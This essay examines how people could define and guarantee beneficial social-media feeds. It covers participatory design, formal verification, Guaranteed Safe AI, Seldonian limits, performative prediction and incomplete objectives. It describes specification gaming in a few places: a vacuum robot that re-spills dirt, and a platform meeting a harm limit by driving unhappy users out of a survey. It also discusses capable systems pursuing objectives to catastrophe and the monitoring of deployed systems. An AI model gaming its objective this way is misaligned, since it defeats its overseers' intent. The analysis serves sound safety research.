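Participatory design gives people a more detailed role. Ekstrand, Razi and colleagues (2025) write in *Recommending With, Not For* that company designers usually think of a change, test it on old data, perhaps show it to a few users and then compare versions on live traffic. Users only react to the change, and only in ways the designers have chosen to record. Ekstrand and colleagues want users, creators and others affected by a system to help choose its goals and decide how to measure success. Participatory design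 began in Scandinavian trade unions, which wanted workers to have a say in the technology their employers brought in.

One well-known example comes from 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity that sends donated food to organisations that need it. In a 2019 project called WeBuildAI, donors, volunteers, recipients and staff each helped to build a model of how they would choose which organisation gets a donation. The models ranked the possible recipients of each donation, and the software combined the rankings with the Borda count. This approach would be harder to use on a global social network, which has many kinds of stakeholder with different aims, than at a charity where a few kinds of stakeholder shared the aim of feeding people.

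### Who takes part and who sets the agenda

Under these procedures, the better feed is the one the right people would choose in the right way. This seems to avoid the need to define "beneficial", but somebody still has to decide who the right people are. If X asked its users to set the reply weight, the shopkeeper without an account would have no vote, although a rumour could ruin her. If it asked everyone the feed affects, it would first have to decide which effects count, which is part of what people disagree about.

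Whoever chooses the question also has power. In the example of the three feeds, the order of the votes determined which one won. An organiser can also determine the winner by leaving an option out. In 2022 Meta worked with Stanford University on a forum about bullying in virtual reality, with more than 6,000 people from 32 countries. The participants may have discussed the subject thoughtfully, but they had no chance to say that they would rather discuss how Facebook ranks news. Participatory design can have the same weakness. Ekstrand and colleagues describe traditional projects in which the leader may choose the values, the team and the budget, while ordinary users influence the project mostly by reacting to prototypes.

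The people who carry out a forum's decision also have to interpret it. Stray says that platforms make thousands of experimental changes a year, in a process that looks like a complicated negotiation between teams watching different measurements. A forum couldn't vote on all of those changes. If it asked for a feed that "informs people without upsetting them", an engineer would have to turn that into weights, much as Facebook's engineers turned "meaningful" into 30 points for a comment.

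Most people also would not accept every result of a fair procedure. If a properly chosen forum voted to hide every post by members of a religious minority, we would say it had made a mistake, however well it had followed its rules. So we already have some views about what makes a feed bad that don't depend on any procedure. Gabriel's appeal to human rights can supply limits on what a procedure may decide, but people have to agree on them before the voting starts.

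A procedure moves the disagreement to different questions, some of which may be easier to settle. Two people who will never agree on how much weight a reply should get may still agree that X's owner shouldn't decide alone, or that people who lose from a change should be told why and be able to appeal. They may also agree to try a weight for a year and then look at the results. That is easier to accept than a permanent definition, because whoever loses this year can hope to persuade the others next time.

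## What can be guaranteed once a definition is fixed

Suppose a citizen forum decides that, for the next year, a feed counts as beneficial if the average harm to its users does not exceed a set limit. People can then set aside their dispute about what is good and ask whether engineers can guarantee that a feed will meet this definition.

Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016), in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, describe the form such a promise takes. It needs a specification, which is a precise statement of the properties the system must have. An engineer who proves that the system meets its specification has proved a conditional statement:

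$$\text{if the environment satisfies } \varphi, \text{ then the system's behaviour satisfies } \psi$$

Here $\varphi$ stands for the assumptions and $\psi$ for the requirements. For example, a platform might promise that nobody under 16 will see a video labelled as dieting advice, on the assumption that users give their real ages.

A system with a correct proof can still fail to be beneficial. The proof's assumptions may be false, as when a 14-year-old enters her mother's date of birth, or the system may meet its requirements and people may still dislike the result. The platform could keep its promise while teenagers watched near-starvation diets labelled as cookery. Russell and colleagues give the example of a robot vacuum cleaner that has to clean up as much dirt as possible. It can do best by repeatedly emptying its container onto the floor and cleaning up the same dirt. Its designers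 should have specified a clean floor. A platform that measured its success by how many harmful videos it removed would have a similar problem, because its results would improve if people posted more of them.

Engineers distinguish verification, which checks that a system meets its specification, from validation, which checks that the specification captures what people need or want. Only verification can end in a proof. To prove that meeting the specification leads to benefit, we would need a separate formal definition of benefit. We could then use that definition as the specification, but we would still have to ask whether it was right. Russell and colleagues add that programmers often find it harder to write a correct specification than correct code.

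Proofs about software can be useful. For example, programmers have proved that seL4, the core of an operating system, meets a specification that rules out crashes and unsafe operations. They could do this because they know how a processor responds to each instruction. Proving that a recommender system benefits teenagers would require similar knowledge of how they respond to the videos it shows them, which nobody has.

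### A model, a specification and a verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to extend guarantees from what software does to its effects on the world. The approach has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system affects the world. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof that the system meets the specification, or a limit on the probability that it fails to, assuming the world model is right.

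To guarantee that a feed won't harm people's sleep, for instance, a platform could specify at most a 1% chance that users lose more than ten minutes a night on average. Its world model would use what the feed shows people, and when, to predict how long they sleep. The verifier would use the model to calculate the chance that the average loss exceeds ten minutes.

Each part can be more or less rigorous. World models range from a simulator whose workings nobody understands to models derived from the laws of physics. Specifications range from the intuitions of human judges to an account of everything people want in every situation, which nobody has. Verifiers range from improvised tests to proofs short enough for a person to check. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that engineers can't model social life as rigorously as they can model a sensor.

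An obvious objection is that society is too complex for anyone to build a good enough model. Dalrymple and colleagues make three replies:

1. A world model can include its own uncertainty. If it has at most a probability $\varepsilon$ of being wrong at each step, a guarantee that depends on it holds for $n$ steps with a probability of at least $(1-\varepsilon)^n$.
2. An AI system that could carry out complicated plans against humanity would have to predict the world well, so if such systems are possible, good world models are possible too.
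3. Every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model makes those assumptions explicit.

The first reply works only if somebody can estimate $\varepsilon$. If a model of users' sleep has a 0.1% chance of being wrong on any given day, a guarantee based on it has at least a 97% chance of holding for a month and at least a 69% chance of holding for a year. If the daily chance is 1%, the lower bound for a year falls to less than 3%. Engineers can test a sensor thousands of times to learn how often it fails, but they have much less evidence about how often a model of public opinion fails.

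The second reply doesn't apply to feeds, because a recommender system can harm people without understanding society. After Facebook changed its ranking in 2018, a Polish party started posting more negative messages. To have this effect, the software only had to predict comments and reactions, which required no model of Polish politics.

The third reply is right, and an explicit model also has a political advantage, because regulators and the public can challenge assumptions they can read. But an explicit model doesn't make the guarantee easier to get. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that if nobody can model an effect well enough to guarantee it, presumably no other method can guarantee it either. This is a reason to promise less about a feed's effects on society.

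### Three kinds of promise

The promises a platform could make about a feed differ in how much of the world they depend on.

| Promise about | Example | What it depends on | Best support available |
|---|---|---|---|
| The list shown | No posts from accounts the user has blocked | The software working as designed | A proof, or a check of every feed |
| Average outcomes for users | Average harm of at most 0.20 | A good measure of harm, and test users who resemble later users | A statistical limit |
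| Effects on society | Elections stay as fair as they were | How millions of people, parties and newspapers respond | Estimates and monitoring |

A platform can guarantee many properties of the list almost completely. Before the user sees her 35 posts, a short program can check each author against the accounts she has blocked. This requires no world model, because the guarantee concerns only the software's inputs and outputs. The same is true of a requirement to show posts in date order and of most of California's definition of an addictive feed.

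Some promises about the list depend on a detector's accuracy. To enforce "no false health claims", the software can check only whether a detector has flagged a post. If the detector misses 10% of false claims, the platform can guarantee a list without flagged posts, but not one without false claims.

Promises about the list are also the least related to what people care about. A user could see no posts from blocked accounts, have every post in date order and still be miserable. To promise anything about her well-being, the platform has to measure what happens to people.

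### A limit on average harm

Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, describe a way to turn such measurements into a guarantee. The person using the algorithm decides what counts as undesirable behaviour and how large a risk of it to accept. The algorithm must then satisfy

$$\Pr\big(g(a(D)) \le 0\big) \ge 1 - \delta$$

Here $D$ is the data, $a(D)$ is the feed the algorithm produces from it, $g$ is positive when the feed breaks the limit, and $\delta$ is the accepted risk. Thomas and colleagues call such algorithms Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* novels.

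The algorithm uses one part of the data to choose a promising feed and the rest to test whether that feed stays within the limit. Testing on the data used to choose the feed would be unreliable, because the feed may have done well there by luck. If the test doesn't provide enough confidence that the feed stays within the limit, the algorithm returns "no solution found".

Suppose the forum has chosen a formal definition of harm and a scale from 0 (no harm) to 1 (the worst harm on the scale). It requires average harm of at most 0.20, with 95% confidence. A platform tries a new feed on a random sample of users and finds average harm of 0.18. The true average for all users could be higher, so the platform has to add a margin for chance. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, gives the margin for $n$ independent scores between 0 and 1:

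$$\text{margin} = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

With 95% confidence, $\delta$ is 0.05.

| Users tested | Average harm observed | Margin | Upper limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.18 | 0.012 | 0.192 | Pass |
| 1,000 | 0.18 | 0.039 | 0.219 | Fail |

The feed that fails has the same average measured harm as the one that passes. It fails because the platform has too little evidence to approve it, and it would need about 3,750 users to pass with that average. A company might complain that this is unfair to a good feed. The forum can answer that it wanted protection against bad feeds, and that the company can recruit more users.

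The 95% describes how reliable the test is, not the share of users who are safe. If a feed's true average harm is above 0.20, the test will wrongly pass it at most 5% of the time. An average of 0.18 could mean that every user scores 0.18, or that 18% of users suffer the worst possible harm and the rest suffer none.

The forum can set separate limits for groups it is worried about, but each group then needs enough people. If 500 of the 10,000 users are girls under 18, the margin for them is 0.055, so their observed average must be about 0.145 or lower. The forum also has to limit how often a company can retry. If a company tests twenty feeds that are all slightly too harmful, with new users each time, the chance that at least one passes can be as high as 64%.

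This method cannot provide certainty. An earlier version, *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, 2017), states that it is generally impossible to guarantee that a machine learning system will never behave undesirably. UMass' *AI Safety*, a plain account of the method, explains that an algorithm could never act if it had to be certain.

### A limit compared with a penalty

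Thomas and colleagues tested their approach on records from 43,303 Brazilian students. Ordinary algorithms that predicted grades from entrance exams overestimated men's grades and underestimated women's, with a gap of about 0.3 points on a four-point scale. The researchers set their algorithm to keep the gap within 0.05 with about 95% probability, and it did.

Their other main test is more relevant to feeds. They simulated people with type 1 diabetes and had algorithms adjust how much insulin to inject before meals. Too much insulin causes dangerously low blood sugar. An ordinary algorithm penalized low blood sugar in its objective but still often proposed treatments that made it more common. The Seldonian algorithm never did so in 200 trials. It needed one to five months of simulated data to find a safe improvement.

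X's negative weight on reports is a penalty like the one in the ordinary algorithm, so predicted engagement can outweigh it. With X's August weights, a 10% chance of a reply adds 0.5 to a post's score, while a 0.1% chance of a report subtracts only 0.234. No amount of engagement can make up for breaking a limit. The diabetes result comes from a simulator and one kind of algorithm, so it doesn't show how much safer a feed with limits would be, but the difference between a penalty and a limit applies to feeds too.

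Thomas and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't give machines moral values and can't prevent harms that nobody thought to specify. If the forum defines harm as anxiety and lost sleep, a feed can pass the test while misinforming everyone. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) points out that a Seldonian algorithm can certify the solution it produces itself but can't regulate one that another algorithm has already trained. An auditor could still apply the same kind of statistical test to a finished feed and reject it if it fails, but would need another method to make it safer.

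### When users affect each other

Hoeffding's inequality requires the users' scores to be independent, meaning that knowing one person's score doesn't help predict another's. This assumption is reasonable for patients who take a pill at home, but not for users of a social network, where one user's angry reply can change the score of the person who receives it.

Suppose the 10,000 users are pupils in 500 school classes of 20. In the extreme case, a cruel joke either spreads through a whole class or doesn't reach it, so all 20 classmates have the same score. The platform then has only 500 independent observations. The margin rises from 0.012 to 0.055 and the upper limit rises to 0.235, so the feed fails.

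Real classmates don't all have the same score, but even a weak correlation between their scores can change the result. If the correlation is 0.1, a standard correction divides the number of users by $1 + 19 \times 0.1 = 2.9$. The 10,000 pupils then provide about as much evidence as 3,450 independent users. The upper limit is just over 0.20, so the feed narrowly fails.

The platform could treat each class as one observation and test about 3,750 classes, or 75,000 pupils. That would work if classes didn't affect each other, but pupils have friends in other classes, and a joke can spread through a whole town. If the platform treats towns as the units, even a test in 100 towns has a margin of 0.122. For effects that spread across a country, such as a change in how politicians campaign, the whole country is one observation.

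Hoeffding's inequality allows for the largest possible variation between scores. If towns are similar, a platform can use other statistical tests with narrower margins, but these often rely on approximations. Thomas and colleagues use the term "quasi-Seldonian" for algorithms that depend on reasonable but false assumptions. Russell and colleagues note that statistical guarantees for learning systems mostly cover unrealistically simple conditions, such as independent data, and even then can require enormous samples.

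Influence between users also causes a problem that a larger sample can't solve. Suppose a platform tests a new feed on 10,000 users while millions of others keep the old one. Average harm is 0.18 in the test but would be 0.25 if everyone had the new feed, because authors would then start writing for it. The platform needs to estimate the 0.25, but testing more people in the same way would only give it a more precise estimate of the 0.18.

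### When the feed changes the data

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies predictions that change the outcomes they predict. In the paper's example, a bank predicts that a customer may not repay a loan and charges her a high interest rate, which makes her less likely to repay. The paper notes that recommendations have the same effect, because they shape people's tastes and therefore what people consume.

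Let $\theta$ be the settings of a predictive model and $D(\theta)$ the data that people produce when a platform uses it. The model's performative risk is its average loss on those data:

$$PR(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim D(\theta)}\,\ell(Z;\theta)$$

Here $\ell$ is a machine-learning loss function, so it measures prediction error, not harm. A model is performatively stable if no other model would predict better on the data that the first model produced. It is performatively optimal if no other model would have a lower performative risk when each is evaluated on the data it would produce.

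We can turn one of their examples into a feed with equal numbers of angry and calm posts. If the feed ranks both kinds alike, people open 70% of the angry posts and 30% of the calm ones. But the feed ranks posts higher when its model predicts that people will open them, and people then open those posts more. Suppose that for every 10 points by which the prediction for angry posts exceeds 50%, people open 2 more of every 100 angry posts and 2 fewer of every 100 calm ones. The platform retrains its model on the latest data in each round.

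| Round | Predicted opening of angry posts | Actual opening |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 70% |
| After one retraining | 70% | 74% |
| After two | 74% | 74.8% |
| Eventually | 75% | 75% |

At 75%, the prediction is right and retraining changes nothing, so the model is stable. People now open more angry posts and fewer calm ones than when the feed treated both kinds alike, but the calculation doesn't measure whether this is good for them.

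The stable model is not the optimal one, meaning the one with the lowest average squared error. A model that predicts 83% for angry posts would lead people to open about 77% of them. Its predictions are wrong, but its average squared error is 0.183, slightly lower than the stable model's 0.188, because it makes people's behaviour more extreme and therefore easier to predict. So even the optimal model in this theory can be one that changes how its users behave.

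Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining leads to a single stable model if the loss changes smoothly, the loss rises steeply enough as the settings move away from the best ones, and people do not react too strongly to changes in the model. The last condition is $\varepsilon < \gamma/\beta$, where $\beta$ measures the smoothness, $\gamma$ the steepness and $\varepsilon$ the strength of the reaction. Each retraining then multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$. Under similar conditions, they also prove that every stable model is close to every optimal one.

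If any of the three conditions fails, retraining may never settle. Suppose an app recommends quiet cafés. If it predicts that a café will be empty, everyone goes there, and if it predicts a crowd, everyone stays away. Each time the company retrains the app on the latest data, the prediction flips and is wrong again.

*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) gives a more general result, and mentions recommender systems as an example of where this retraining happens. It shows that any "no-regret" algorithm converges to performative stability, however people react to its models. An algorithm is no-regret if, over time, it does about as well on average as the best single model would have done on the same data. When no single model is stable, as in the café example, the stable outcome has to be a mixture of models from which the company picks at random.

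These results guarantee that a platform's predictions will eventually fit the behaviour they cause. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes the field's aim as finding models that work well on the data they themselves bring about. This is useful to a forum that wants to test for harm, because a test run before people have adjusted to the feed may soon be out of date. But the results do not ensure that average harm will be low, since it can settle at 0.60 as well as at 0.10.

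The theory also assumes that a given model produces the same data whenever the platform uses it. Feeds seem to break this assumption. In the 2023 experiment on X, the ranked feed led some people to follow new accounts, which would stay in their feeds after a return to chronological order. A guarantee based on data from before the ranked feed might then not hold.

### Maximising part of what matters

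A platform whose data have settled may still be maximising the wrong thing. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, study what happens when a system's objective includes only some of the things people care about. In one example, a designer cares equally about a feed's advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of its content and the well-being of the community, but the objective includes only the first two because they are easier to measure. Space in the feed and users' attention are limited, so improving one thing eventually means giving up another. They represent this limit by capping the sum of the squares of the four scores at 100.

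Suppose the feed starts in date order, scoring 1 on both revenue and engagement quality and 7 on both diversity and well-being. The system then improves its objective step by step.

| Revenue and engagement quality, each | Diversity and well-being, each | What the system maximises | What the designer cares about |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

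At first, the system looks like a success, because revenue and engagement quality rise by more than diversity and well-being fall. After the second row, every further increase in the measured score makes the feed worse, and by the end the feed is worse than it was at the start. The score rises throughout, so a designer who looked only at it could not tell the good changes from the bad ones.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove a general theorem about this pattern. Let $s$ be the list of scores for everything the designer cares about, $U(s)$ how good the result is for her, and $C(s) \le 0$ the limit on what is possible. Both functions are continuous and rise with every score, so more of anything is better but uses up resources. The main condition is that for every level $u$, the set

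$$\{\,s : C(s) \le 0 \text{ and } U(s) \ge u\,\}$$

is compact. Roughly, this means that if we push the world far enough in any direction, the result becomes either impossible or bad. The theorem also requires that at least one of the things missing from the objective can fall far enough. Then, for any objective that leaves something out and any level $u$, however low, full optimisation eventually brings the designer down to $u$ or below. It doesn't matter which things she leaves out or how the system works.

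The second requirement matters a lot. In the table no score can fall below zero, so the total can't fall below 14.14. If the designer added diversity to the objective, the system would end with three scores of about 5.8 and a well-being score of zero, for a total of 17.3. That is better than the starting point even though the objective is incomplete, so the theorem doesn't imply that every incomplete objective is worse than none. It is most worrying for things that can get much worse, such as a teenager's mental health or public order.

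The theorem also assumes that the system keeps optimising as far as it can. Real companies stop earlier because engineers get complaints, users leave, and managers change the objective, as Facebook's did several times after 2018. Some goods also don't compete with what the system maximises. If users who sleep better come back more often, a feed that maximises visits over a year may improve their sleep even if nobody included sleep in the objective.

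In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) study objectives that score only outcomes, regardless of how a system brings them about. They conclude that, under certain conditions, an extremely capable system pursuing a fixed objective of this kind will tend to cause a catastrophe unless its designers supply an impractically large amount of information about what they want. This applies both to objectives that people write by hand and to those that a system learns from people's choices.

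In this theory, the danger comes from competence. A robot that moves its joints at random will fall over and lie there, but a superintelligent robot with an arbitrary goal would rearrange the world to achieve it. The theorem gives a reason to expect that an objective that seems harmless with a weak system may become harmful with a stronger one. It is not evidence that today's feeds are close to catastrophe, because they are far less capable than such a robot. The theorem also poses a difficulty for Guaranteed Safe AI, because it suggests that the specification may have to contain far more information than anyone can write down.

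Marklund and colleagues also prove that limiting a system's capability by the right amount can produce valuable results as well as prevent catastrophe. In the table, this would mean stopping at the second row. But to know when to stop, the designer has to track diversity and well-being, which she left out because they were hard to measure.

### Limits in place of maximisation

One remedy is to give the system a requirement that it can fully meet. Dalrymple and colleagues want safety specifications to have this property because a system that has met its requirement gains nothing by optimizing further. A feed can meet a requirement to keep average harm at or below 0.20, but it can never finish maximizing engagement.

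The platform still has to choose among the feeds that pass. If it picks the most engaging one, it may use up any safety margin. For example, it could replace a feed with average harm of 0.10 with a more engaging one at 0.19, nearly doubling the harm while still keeping its promise. Outcomes that have no limit can also get worse, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe.

Setting a limit can also make the measure behind it less reliable. Dalrymple and colleagues cite Goodhart's law: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". If the forum measures harm by a survey, a platform could meet the limit by improving people's lives or by annoying its unhappiest users until they stop answering. An algorithm that tries thousands of feeds might do the latter without anyone intending it.

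Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider a stronger limit, under which the system may not change anything its objective leaves out. Gains in the objective are then real gains for the designer. But the feed in the table could not improve at all under this rule, because its scores of 1, 1, 7 and 7 already use up the whole allowance of 100, and revenue can't rise unless something else falls. The rule is also hard to apply, because engineers would have to hold constant a long list of things that nobody has managed to write down.

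People who disagree about benefit could each set a limit and approve only feeds that meet them all. Suppose one group limits lost sleep, another limits false beliefs and a third limits hostility. A feed that meets all three limits gives each group something it cares about, and nobody has to decide which concern matters most. But there may be no such feed. UMass' account gives the example of definitions of fairness that no algorithm can satisfy at the same time. If the algorithm returns "no solution found", the groups have to decide whose limit to relax, which brings back the disagreement they were trying to avoid.

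### A system that is unsure of its goal

Another remedy is to build a system that treats its objective as something it must learn. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, which Dalrymple and colleagues discuss, a person and a machine play a game with a shared reward, but only the person knows what earns it. The machine does best by learning from the person and responding to her corrections.

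Suppose a user has watched several dieting videos. The system estimates a 70% chance that more of them would be worth +10 to her and a 30% chance that she has an eating disorder and they would be worth −50. Showing them has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 50 = −8. If the system can ask her first, which lowers the value by 1, and she answers accurately, it shows the videos only when they are good for her and gets an expected value of 0.7 × 10 − 1 = 6. A system that took her viewing as proof of what she wanted would assign no value to asking.

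This works only if the system has a good theory of how people's behaviour and answers relate to what is good for them. A user with an eating disorder may sincerely say that she wants the videos. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that most kinds of data can't uniquely determine a person's preferences, even in unlimited amounts. Session length, for example, can't uniquely determine them in the model of the user who can't stop scrolling.

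The game also has only one person in it. If a million users want different things, a system that knew exactly what each of them wants would still need a rule for combining their preferences before it could choose a feed for them all.

### Monitoring and revision

The remaining remedy is to assume that the definition, the model and the objective will all be partly wrong, and to keep correcting them. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give an example of how this could work. At the start, the designer values a little more revenue or engagement quality much more than the diversity or well-being lost to get it, so she should tell the system to maximise revenue and engagement quality. She should stop it when all four scores reach 5, because no further exchange is worth making.

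She can also combine revision with the rule against side effects. First she holds well-being and engagement quality constant and lets the system exchange diversity for revenue until both are at 5. Then she lets it exchange well-being for engagement quality in the same way. This also leads to the best possible total, 20, even though each objective was incomplete. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, with diminishing returns, this procedure reaches the best result in general if the designer always chooses to exchange the things that are most and least valuable at that moment.

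These proofs require demanding conditions. The designer has to know how much each thing matters at every stage, so she needs at least a local answer to what is beneficial. When she relies on revision alone, the system must also avoid wasting resources, for example by destroying diversity without gaining any revenue. Without that assumption, the only way to rule out a loss is to switch the system off immediately. The system must also not change the world faster than she can react to it.

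Dalrymple and colleagues also propose that operators monitor a running system for signs that its world model is wrong, and keep a backup ready. They suggest approving a system for a fixed period and letting it continue only if it passes again. For a feed, the forum could grant approval for three months, with showing posts in date order as the backup. Date order would be easy to switch on, but the forum would have to test it too, since it might also exceed the harm limit.

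Monitoring works better when a harm shows up quickly. If a new ranking makes people sleep less, a platform could find out within weeks and restore the old one. If it slowly weakens trust in elections, the evidence may take years to appear, and by then the platform will have changed its ranking many times. To learn what one change did to a whole society, a company would have to leave its feed alone for years, or give different towns different feeds for that long and compare them.
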